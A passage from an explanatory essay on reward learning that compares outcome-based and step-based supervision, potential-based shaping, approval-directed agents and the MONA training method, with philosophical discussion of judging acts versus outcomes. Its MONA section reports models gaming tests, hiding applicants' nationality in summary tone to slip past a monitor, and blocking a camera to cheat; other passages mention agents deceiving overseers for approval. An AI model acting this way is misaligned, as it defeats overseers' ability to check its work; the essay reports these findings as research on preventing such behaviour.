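Here N is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and δ is the allowed chance that the bound fails. C measures how well the data cover what the new policy does.

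The proof relies on different solutions passing through the same state. Suppose a state has two ways in and two ways out, and the data covers all four combinations. If the learner overrates one way in by 1, it must underrate both ways out by 1 to fit the totals. The other way in leads to the same two ways out, so the learner must overrate it by 1 too. The errors cancel on every complete route, so they don't affect which route looks best.

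Under the bound, keeping the error fixed requires the amount of data, n, to grow with the cube of the number of steps, H. Going from 10 to 20 steps therefore multiplies the data required by eight, if C stays the same. The claim that outcome supervision is no harder than process supervision "up to polynomial factors" allows for this kind of increase. If the data required instead doubled with every extra step, going from 10 to 20 steps would multiply it by 1,024.

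The answer then depends on C, the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes an action in some state and how often the policy that produced the data did. Suppose the data come from an agent that makes 20 random choices between left and right, and the new policy always goes right. Only about one in a million of the recorded sequences goes right every time. But if the state is just the number of choices made so far, about half the recorded choices in each state go right, so C is only 2.

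If the state is the full history, C is about a million, because the state in which an agent has gone right 19 times is itself rare. A language model's state is usually its whole transcript, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures of coverage are then essentially the same. Their guarantee is therefore much weaker for chatbots than for a robot that can reach the same place by many routes. The guarantee also assumes data collected in advance, and they leave models that gather data as they learn to future work.

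The theorem extends to comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model, but if total rewards range from 0 to V, the error bound is multiplied by V × e^(2V). Raising V from 1 to 3 then multiplies the data required by about 27,000, because nearly unanimous choices give little information about how much better one trajectory is. This version also assumes that raters judge the true total reward of each complete trajectory, so it does not account for mistaken forecasts.

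### Rewarding progress

A lab can turn final results into step rewards if it can complete a problem many times from any step. The simplest step reward is the Q-function, the expected return after taking an action. Jia and colleagues use a small example to show that this reward can mislead.

An agent first chooses between rooms B and C, with no reward for the choice. In room B, it can then take an action worth 1 or an action worth 0. In room C, the actions are worth 2/3 and 1/2. Suppose the forecasts come from a weak policy that enters room B and would take the worse action in either room.

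| Route | True return | Total of Q-values | Total of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room B, better action | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Room B, worse action | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Room C, better action | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| Room C, worse action | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

A model trained on Q-values goes to room C and loses a third of the achievable reward. It gets credit for a later reward of 1/2 when it enters room C, then gets that credit again when it takes the final action. Training on advantages avoids this double counting.

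In general, if the forecasts come from a policy μ, then

expected total of advantages = return of the new policy − return of μ

The return of μ is fixed, so maximizing the total of advantages maximizes the true return, however weak μ is. In the example, μ's return is zero, so the totals equal the true returns.

The model does have to maximize the total, though. Room C looks better on the first step alone, with an advantage of 1/2 against 0 for room B. Picking the action with the highest advantage at every step is safe when the forecasts assume the best possible behaviour, as they do in the regret account of how people choose, but it can go wrong when the forecasts come from a weak policy.

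This suggests asking raters how much a step improved the chances of success, rather than how good the chances are after it. Raters who judge only the current chances will give high grades to every step of a solution that was always going to succeed, including the useless ones. But both judgments depend on the rater's forecasts, and the theorem assumes accurate forecasts of what μ would go on to achieve.

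### When early steps leave little trace

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, is more pessimistic about learning from final results. Suppose a piece of work is always on either the right or the wrong track, each step has a 5% chance of switching tracks, and a check at the end shows which track it finished on. Being on the right track rather than the wrong one with k steps left raises the chance of success by 0.9^k. That is 12 percentage points for 20 steps and half a point for 50. Detecting the smaller difference takes about 560 times as much data.

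Emadi proves a general version. Let Δ² measure how easy it is to tell a good step from a bad one immediately afterwards, and let η be the largest share of this signal that survives each later step. With n final results, a learner cannot reliably judge steps that are further from the end than about

ln(n × Δ²) / ln(1/η)

With a million results, Δ² = 0.1 and η = 0.9, this critical horizon is 109 steps. If η is 0.7, it shrinks to 32 steps. Doubling the data at η = 0.9 adds fewer than seven steps. Adding checks along the way helps much more, because a step's signal then has to last only until the next check. If every step loses the same share of the signal, evenly spaced checks work best.

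The two papers make different assumptions. Emadi considers processes where the C in Jia and colleagues' bound grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the bound no longer guarantees that a manageable amount of data is enough.

Jia and colleagues ask how well the trained model will perform, while Emadi asks whether a learner can tell if a particular step was good. In the example with two tracks, never noticing a mistake made 50 steps before the end lowers the learner's success rate by half a percentage point. That loss is small if only the final result matters, but missing the mistake could be serious if a student will read the reasoning.

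The signal can also fade because success is rare, which does much more harm. Suppose every step must be right and no mistake can be repaired. If each of 100 steps is right 90% of the time, only about 3 in 100,000 attempts succeed. A learner then sees so few successes that it can hardly find out which early steps make them possible.

Step labels help here, but adding them up rewards getting many steps right rather than getting the final result right. Emadi gives the example of a process with 100 steps that are each right 99% of the time. On average 99 steps are right, but all 100 are right in only 37% of attempts. In a small test of 50 solutions written by a language model, 16% had a wrong answer despite a step score of at least 0.8 out of 1.

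### When step rewards preserve the best result

In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) state that training on step rewards is safe exactly when, in every situation, each action that maximizes the expected total of step rewards also maximizes the expected final result. Otherwise, a model can maximize its expected step rewards and still get worse final results than it could have.

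Suppose a grader gives 0.9 to a step that leads to success 50% of the time, and 0.6 to an alternative that leads to success 70% of the time. If the later grades are the same either way, training on these grades favours the first step and lowers the success rate from 70% to 50%. This can happen even if the grader makes no mistakes. If the grades measure validity, the first step may be a correct calculation that makes no progress, and the second a loosely worded idea that usually works.

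The condition applies to total grades, so later grades can make up for a step where the better option was graded lower. If the second option's own grade is 0.3 lower but the steps after it earn 0.4 more on average, its total is 0.1 higher and training correctly favors it.

The grades also don't have to be accurate. Grades of 0.1 and 0.2 would badly misstate the chances of success but still put the two steps in the right order. Wu and colleagues prove that the order stays correct whenever every expected total is off by less than half the gap between the best action and the next best. The gap here is 0.2, so errors below 0.1 don't change the order. When the gap is smaller, the grades must be more accurate, but choosing the wrong action also matters less.

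They tested the condition on an agent that has to identify a hidden target. The agent can answer straight away or accept a penalty to consult tools that give noisy clues. The task is simple enough that the best policy can be calculated exactly. Agents rewarded for the final result behaved much like that policy. Agents rewarded for the immediate progress of each step behaved more like a rule that looks only one consultation ahead. Such a rule can skip a clue that is useless alone but decisive when combined with another.

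The researchers then varied how much credit a step received for later progress, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). They checked the ordering condition in situations where the best policy and the short-sighted rule disagree. As the credit rose from 0.5 to 0.7, the step rewards went from mostly violating the condition to mostly satisfying it, and the agents' choices shifted over the same range. The last violations disappeared between 0.90 and 0.95.

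A small pretrained language model showed the same contrast between final and one-step rewards when given plain-language descriptions of the tools. But these are tidy tasks with hand-written graders, and Wu and colleagues don't claim their results cover the errors of a learned grader.

### Potential-based shaping

There is a way to give step rewards that satisfies the ordering condition automatically, provided that somebody eventually checks the final result. Potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999, starts with any function Φ that assigns a number to each situation. The reward for a step becomes

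new reward = old reward + β × Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

where β is the discount factor and Φ must be zero once the task is over. When the rewards are added up with discounting, each Φ appears once with a plus and once with a minus. All of them cancel except the first, which no later action can change. Shaping therefore leaves the best policy as it was.

The grades in the reversal can serve as Φ. Suppose the grader scored the situation before the choice at 0.4, success is worth 1, and there is no discounting.

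| | Step graded 0.9 | Step graded 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the step | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 |
| Average reward at the end | 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 | 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 |
| Average total | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The first step still gets more reward immediately, but the model loses the excess when the work fails more often than the grade implied. The second step ends up 0.2 ahead, exactly the difference in their chances of success. Accurate grades would give the same totals, but the model would learn faster because it would get useful feedback right after the step.

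Shaping would also have removed the incentive for the agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* to wait at the top of the ladder. The agent would get a reward once for climbing towards the key, get nothing more for waiting, and lose the same amount if it climbed back down.

The guarantee depends entirely on the final result. Without that 1 for success, both steps in the table would have a total of −0.4, and training would favor neither. If developers instead leave Φ in place at the end, the total becomes the last grade minus the first, and the model learns to finish in whatever situation the grader gives the highest grade.

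### Step-checking learned from final results

Fan and colleagues found in September 2026 that a model can learn to check steps without being given any step labels. Their method, TIPS, trains a model to read a problem and a proposed solution, write out its reasoning, label each step of the solution as valid or invalid, and predict whether the final answer is correct. The model earns a reward only if that prediction is right.

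In one example, a solution gives the value of zero raised to an enormous power as 1, because any positive number raised to the power zero is 1. The checker marks that step as invalid because it swaps the base and the exponent, and concludes that the answer is wrong. If careful checking leads to correct verdicts more often than guessing does, rewarding correct verdicts will reinforce careful checking.

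ProcessBench measures how well models find the first error in a flawed solution and recognize solutions that have none. Training on about 3,200 solutions with known outcomes raised a small, 4-billion-parameter model's score from 60.3 to 85.2. GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude-4.7-Opus scored about 79 as judges without special training, and OpenAI's older o1-mini scored 87.9. A model trained on the human labels that Lightman and colleagues released scored 56.5, though its base model was older.

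Fan and colleagues found that training raised the score of an untrained version of the model by 13.9 points when it wrote out its thinking before giving labels, but by only 0.7 points when it gave labels without thinking first.

Their theory shows when the method should work. Measured in bits, the information that the checker's thinking contains about which steps are valid is at least

uncertainty about the result before thinking − uncertainty due to wrong verdicts − uncertainty left once every step's validity is known

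Suppose the checker starts with no idea whether an answer is right, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If it ends up wrong 10% of the time, the second term is 0.47 bits. In mathematics, knowing which steps are valid almost settles whether the answer is right, so the last term might be 0.1 bits. The thinking must then contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.1 = 0.43 bits of information about the steps. If the last term were 0.6 bits, the bound would be negative and so guarantee nothing.

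That fits the weaker results for agents that search for information or use tools. The same small model's accuracy at finding an agent's first error rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%. Agents often fail because they stop too early or never look for the evidence they need, in which case no single step is clearly wrong.

Verdicts can also improve while step-checking gets worse. One older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, quickly learned to predict whether answers were correct, but its step-checking peaked early and then declined. It had apparently learned to reach a verdict without properly checking the steps. Without some step labels to test against, a developer would see only that the verdicts were getting more accurate and could easily miss the decline.

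### Tasks whose consequences nobody checks

In the symptom example, the AI might state how often the symptom is serious, ask how long the user has had it, and recommend a check-up. Someone can check the stated frequency against medical statistics without knowing what happened to the user. Validity labels can therefore be used for advice too, and they would identify a reassuring reply based on an invented figure.

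But valid steps are a weaker guide to consequences than to correct answers. If a calculation is complete and every step is right, the answer is right too. A reply about the symptom, though, can be accurate in every sentence and still leave the user worse off, perhaps because it is so long that they stop reading before the recommendation. In Fan and colleagues' terms, a lot of uncertainty about the result remains even after we know whether each step is valid.

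Judging other steps requires predicting their effects. The value of asking how long the symptom has lasted depends on what the user says next and does later. Agent developers can estimate the value of such a step from eventual results. If nobody learns the result, a rater has to guess, and the rater's mistaken beliefs can distort the label for every step, just as they can distort the rating of a whole reply.

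When the final result is missing, the theorems must be applied to a substitute, usually the rater's overall verdict. Jia and colleagues' method would then divide the rater's score among the steps, including any part that rests on a mistaken forecast. Shaping would preserve whatever the rater favours, even if the rater is wrong. A lab that sees only the grades of 0.9 and 0.6 also couldn't test the ordering condition, because it couldn't tell that the second step succeeds more often. Ratings given in hindsight could supply some of the missing results, but only for users whom someone follows up with or simulates.

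Step labels could also help to recover values, because they show some of what a rater believes. Suppose a rater marks the claim "this symptom is almost never serious" as correct and then prefers the reassuring reply. That preference would be stronger evidence that they don't mind missed illnesses if they had marked the claim as false. A lab could have raters label the factual claims in both replies before choosing, and use these labels to estimate part of their belief matrix. This would work only for beliefs about claims that appear in the text. Replies rarely mention how likely the reader is to see a doctor, for example, so the labels would rarely show what raters believe about that.

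## Is it a mistake to judge actions instead of outcomes?

A chatbot's reply about a medical symptom matters mostly for its effects, so raters who never see those effects may train the chatbot to do the wrong thing. Yet some AI safety researchers would deliberately keep consequences out of the feedback, because they worry that a system rewarded for results will get them by means nobody would approve of. Many people also think some acts, such as lying, can be wrong even when they turn out well.

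### The case for consequences

*Where do you get your capabilities from?* points out that raters mark down a harmful suggestion because they conclude from theory that it would be harmful, without having tried it. A model trained on their ratings draws on what they already understand, much as a conventional program draws on what its programmer understands. The essay argues that new abilities ultimately come from trying things and keeping what works. Copying people could give a system the skills of the best humans in every field, but could not take it far beyond them.

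People's forecasts can also be poor. In the study by Balepur and colleagues, people could barely tell which of two plans would help them answer a question within three minutes. It would be odd to treat the same kind of judgment as conclusive for medical advice whose effects take months to appear.

Anyone who wants to train an AI on consequences still has to decide which ones are good. If they decide using values inferred from comparisons, a mistaken inference can be worse than none. An observer who wrongly assumed that a misinformed rater knew the true chances of recovery would conclude that the rater wanted patients to suffer. A chatbot that imitated the rater's choices would be too reassuring, but a system that pursued the inferred values would try to make people ill, and it would do more harm the better it predicted consequences.

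### Approval in place of goals

Paul Christiano, who later led the experiments with clips from Atari games, proposed an alternative in 2014. In *Approval directed agents*, on the website Arbital, he imagines a person called Hugh and an AI agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Hugh rarely has to rate anything because Arthur relies on these estimates.

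Christiano expects this design to fail gracefully. If Hugh is too apathetic to rate actions carefully, Arthur does mediocre work and someone notices, whereas a capable system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem. Arthur would also accept a change to its design if Hugh approved, so early mistakes could be corrected.

The drawback is that Arthur acts only on ideas that look good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the less able of the two limits how well Arthur can act. A chess program, for example, should make winning moves even if Hugh thinks they are bad. Christiano hoped to raise this limit by giving the imagined Hugh hours of thought, powerful computers and assistants, and by having each agent help oversee its successor.

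*The spectrum* (2022), by the research organization Ought, makes a similar case about how developers should build AI systems in general. It contrasts two ways to train an AI business adviser. Developers could train the adviser on the eventual returns from trades, hires and product launches, so that it favours decisions that look good in hindsight. Or they could train it on decisions that a human supervisor endorses in advance, after examining them closely with AI tools.

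Ought prefers foresight, partly because many important decisions have no usable results to learn from. It is impractical to wait thirty years to grade a prediction about a vaccine, but people can check the reasoning behind it. Engineers hadn't watched many telescopes like the James Webb Space Telescope succeed, but they trusted it because they understood its parts and its plan. Ought also argues that any measure of results is only a stand-in for what people want. If corrupting sensors or institutions becomes the easiest way to raise the measure, a capable enough system will eventually do that.

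Ought concedes that developers have a strong incentive to optimize for results. They can almost always raise a system's score on one measure by adjusting all its parts for that purpose, even if the parts then stop making sense individually. Computer vision and language processing both moved toward this approach.

### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training method and tested it. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and *Thoughts on process based supervision* treats it as a new name for the approach that Christiano and Ought had argued for. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest

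reward now + expected rewards later

MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgment:

reward now + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still carry out long plans, but training encourages only those whose steps look useful to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this objective gives the agent no incentive to influence later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to win approval for the current step, for instance by making a bad action look good. A model might also cheat over several steps for reasons unrelated to this training.

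In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that trivial code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, better tests. With MONA, the model got a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

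Suppose that easy and thorough tests each earn a reward of 0.9, and that the code then earns 1.0 on the easy tests and 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training uses the totals, 1.9 and 1.5, so it pushes the model towards easy tests. MONA uses only the rewards for the tests themselves, which are equal, so it doesn't push the model towards either kind. But if easy tests were slightly more likely to be correct, MONA would favour them too.

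In another experiment, a model summarized loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while whether the applicant's cash flow was positive or negative predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. When two applications were identical except that one woman was Welsh and the other English, it described the English woman's finances more doubtfully. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

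The monitor probably did not cause the model to hide the information. When the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it favored mentioning nationality, ordinary training still produced the hidden signal. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality.

In the last experiment, an agent on a simulated grid earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both boxes in. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended, but its approval came from a program that could already do the task properly. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, agents had to plan further ahead to do well, but they could still do well without cheating if they didn't plan too far ahead.

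The researchers designed all three tasks so that cheating over several steps would be rewarded, and they did not measure how often such cheating happens in ordinary training.

MONA also suppresses good surprises along with bad ones. In a match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a brilliant move, move 37, that top players at first took for a blunder. An overseer would not have seen its value, so a system trained with MONA would have had great difficulty finding it. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating in a single step, such as a flattering reply or code that recognizes the tests and prints the expected answers. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because they thought people could probably still detect and fix those systems' failures. They developed it for systems whose plans people can no longer follow, and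 models have become much more capable since then.

### Approval is still a forecast

Training a chatbot on ratings of single replies is already myopic, because the reply is the only step and the rater's approval is the only reward. So MONA wouldn't help with the symptom question. The misinformed rater overestimates how much reassurance helps and would still approve of the reassuring reply, so the chatbot would still learn to give it.

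Raters still have to predict outcomes when they judge actions. Christiano advises Hugh, the rater, to rate an action more highly if he expects it to have better consequences. Suppose Arthur, an AI, is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. It thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to any other, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur drives. If Hugh instead gives −1,000 to driving onto a bridge that will collapse, the expected rating for driving falls to about −9, and Arthur waits.

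Hugh could also refuse to approve of crossing unless Arthur knows that the bridge is safe. But a 1% risk is reasonable on some journeys and not on others, and Hugh can't tell which without knowing how bad each consequence would be. Sensible approval therefore depends on values about outcomes as well as on forecasts.

Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on what really happens. In the safest, the overseer asks whether the action would help if the overseer, rather than the agent, were to finish the task. The researchers think the overseer should often predict instead how useful the action will be if the agent continues. The overseer could also leave this prediction to a betting market, but traders might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then unknowingly approve of the cheating.

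At the other extreme, the overseer waits for the real results and bases its approval on them, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. The cheating returned when the researchers tested a method between these extremes, in which a fixed copy of the model made a loan decision from each summary and the success of that decision served as the approval.

Liang and colleagues, by contrast, trained more truthful shopping assistants by showing raters simulated results. Farquhar and colleagues reply that rating in hindsight encourages cheating over several steps, and that developers of very capable systems should keep to foresight and deal with flattery in other ways. Each side may be right about its own cases. Seeing results helps raters catch a lie about a television's resolution, but it also leads them to reward a secret signal in a loan summary. As a compromise, raters could study results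 from elsewhere, such as medical statistics about the symptom, without seeing what followed the reply they are rating. This would improve their forecasts without rewarding the chatbot for the results it brought about.

A system that seeks approval might also try to change the overseer. In *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics* (2026), Steven Byrnes uses a distinction from Abram Demski to explain how to avoid this. An agent that aims for a person's later approval can get that approval by deceiving or brainwashing them, but an agent that judges its plan by what the person would think of it now will reject brainwashing, because the person would object.

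Nobody could inspect every plan that an AI considers, so the AI would need a learned stand-in for the person judging them. Byrnes sees two unsolved problems with this. The stand-in's judgments may differ from the real person's, and it may be unable to assess a plan that involves new science. But Byrnes thinks people sometimes reason in a similar way. For example, someone may be proud of being honest because a person they admire values honesty. They would love that person's praise but would not lie to get it.

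### Acts that matter in themselves

Raters may also reject a lie for reasons unrelated to its effects. Suppose a rater thinks that a comforting lie about the symptom gives the user a 90% chance of recovery and an honest reply gives 80%, and values recovery 5 more than harm. Judged only by its consequences, the lie is better by 0.5. But the rater also counts 1.5 against a reply for lying, so they prefer the honest reply by 1. A learner that is given the rater's beliefs, but assumes that only consequences matter, has to attribute this preference to the honest reply's lower chance of recovery. Because that chance is only 10 percentage points lower, the learner infers that the rater values recovery 10 less than harm.

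The economist Amartya Sen distinguished two kinds of outcome that help explain this error. A culmination outcome is the final result alone, such as recovery. A comprehensive outcome also covers how the result came about, including the act of choice. Recovering after an honest reply and recovering after a lie are the same culmination outcome but different comprehensive outcomes. Savage's theory also allows outcomes to include whatever affects their value. If raters compared two complete stories with the same ending, one with a lie and one without, their choices would show how much the lie mattered to them.

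Counting the act of choosing as part of the outcome can explain choices that otherwise look irrational. In one of Sen's examples, someone always takes the second-largest piece of cake. Offered a small piece and a medium one, they take the small one. When the host adds a large piece, they take the medium one. No ranking of the pieces alone fits both choices. But suppose the pieces are worth 1, 2 and 3, and embarrassment subtracts 5 from the value of taking the largest one on offer. In the first choice, taking the small piece is worth 1 and taking the medium one is worth −3. In the second, the three options are worth 1, 2 and −2, so the person picks the best option both times.

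Raters might behave similarly if their judgment of a reply depends on which other replies they see, perhaps because they avoid the bluntest one. When Ouyang and colleagues split rankings of up to nine replies into pairs, they in effect assumed that raters' judgments don't depend on the other replies in this way.

Who performs the act also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes Abe, who could break a promise to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. One broken promise is better than two, but according to common sense, Abe should keep his. Philosophers who judge acts by outcomes can allow for this by letting each person rank outcomes differently, so Abe's ranking can give more weight to his own broken promise. A chatbot that learned only to minimize lies might tell one lie to prevent two others. Comparisons of replies would rarely reveal this mistake,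 because few replies affect how often other people lie.

### Does every choice maximize something?

If outcomes can include acts, we can turn almost any set of rules into a ranking of outcomes by placing the outcome of every permitted act above the outcome of every forbidden one. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, by the philosopher S. A. Schroeder, mentions someone who assigns infinite disvalue to her own lies. Robert Nozick and others have found this kind of move gimmicky. If every pattern of choice maximizes the value of outcomes, we learn nothing about raters by saying that their choices do.

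Philosophers defend these rankings in different ways. Jamie Dreier thinks judging by acts and judging by outcomes are two notations for the same views, like Celsius and Fahrenheit, so he considers the distinction unimportant. Seth Lazar uses the rankings to apply decision theory to moral rules when the facts are uncertain. Douglas Portmore thinks a ranking can be more than a trick if there are independent reasons for it. For example, if people have a special responsibility for their own promises, Abe has a reason to rank his own broken promise especially low.

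Campbell Brown argues that some moral theories don't fit any ranking of outcomes. An ordinary ranking always has at least one outcome at the top, so it can't reproduce the verdict of a theory that forbids every available act. Another problem comes from W. D. Ross, who held that broken promises are bad because breaking a promise is wrong, not the other way round.

Christopher Howard makes a related objection with a case in which the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. Howard argues that the reason to refuse is the sixth person's worth, and that an outcome ranking replaces this reason with a self-centred preference not to be the one who kills. Portmore replies that the person's worth can explain why you should prefer not to kill them, and that this preference can explain why killing them is wrong.

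The charge of gimmickry raises a practical problem in reward learning. A lab could define each reply's score as the value of the outcome "the chatbot sent this reply". This would make outcome-level values identifiable by definition, but useless to a chatbot that knows more than its raters about what a reply will cause. The lab can avoid this by letting only a short list of acts, such as lying or revealing a secret, count as part of an outcome, the same approach it can use for the appeal of a reply's text.

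### Standards in place of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues question whether AI systems should aim to satisfy preferences at all, over either actions or outcomes. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, which a single score for each option leaves out. Some values may also have no common scale. A rater torn between a kind reply and a frank one might pick each half the time, and the Bradley-Terry model would treat the replies as equally good. If they were equally good, a small improvement to one should make the rater prefer it, but a torn rater might remain torn.

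Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should meet standards appropriate to their social roles, such as the role of a good assistant. The people with a stake in a system would negotiate its standards. Raters might then judge whether a reply about a symptom states the risks accurately and makes clear when to see a doctor, instead of saying which reply they personally prefer.

This would remove some personal taste from the ratings, but people would still need forecasts to decide which standards to adopt. They would still disagree about values too. For example, those who worry more about missed illnesses would want a stricter rule about recommending check-ups. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their proposal as a research agenda and don't claim a decisive argument for it.

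### Replies that change what people want

Judging a reply by its consequences is harder if the reply changes the preferences of the person who will later judge it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people's preferences, from momentary wants to lasting values, change over time and through interaction. After making a choice, people often value the chosen option more than they did before, and the rejected option less. Merely asking about preferences can influence them. People favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told its death rate, though the two figures carry the same information.

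In the earlier example of a rare disaster, reassurance led to a missed illness 2% of the time. Caution was better on average because a missed illness was 100 times as bad as the worry that caution always caused. But months of reassuring replies might make the user more relaxed about illness, so that missing one seems only 30 times as bad as the worry. By that measure, reassurance does only 0.6 times as much harm as caution on average, and the user will sincerely say that reassurance was better. If the chatbot had been cautious all along, the same user would still say that caution was better. Waiting longer for the user's verdict does not help, because users would favor whichever style had shaped their preferences.

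Kanwal and Tran conclude that developers should control how AI systems influence people's preferences over time. For example, people should endorse the changes on reflection, and the changes should not result from manipulation. They accept some influence, since schools and public health campaigns change preferences deliberately. But their framework is theoretical, and somebody still has to decide which changes are acceptable.

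Asking users to approve a plan in advance offers some protection, because they could object to one that would make them careless about their health. However, it leaves the final decision to their earlier selves, who may know less than their later selves.

### Questions of fact and questions of ethics

Experiments could show how well overseers predict the effects of advice, how often systems rewarded for results find schemes that overseers miss, and how much MONA reduces performance on realistic tasks. They could also measure how much talking with a chatbot for months changes what people want. If overseers forecast well and such schemes are common, developers have a strong reason to train on approval. If neither is true, results are the better guide.

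Experiments can't show whether a comforting lie is acceptable when it improves the user's chances, whether a person's earlier or later self should judge a change in their preferences, or who should have a say in a chatbot's standards. The choice between MONA and ordinary training is also partly ethical. Evidence can help people estimate how likely a system is to find a brilliant plan that nobody understands and how likely it is to find a disastrous one, but they still have to decide how much risk of disaster to accept for the chance of a brilliant plan.
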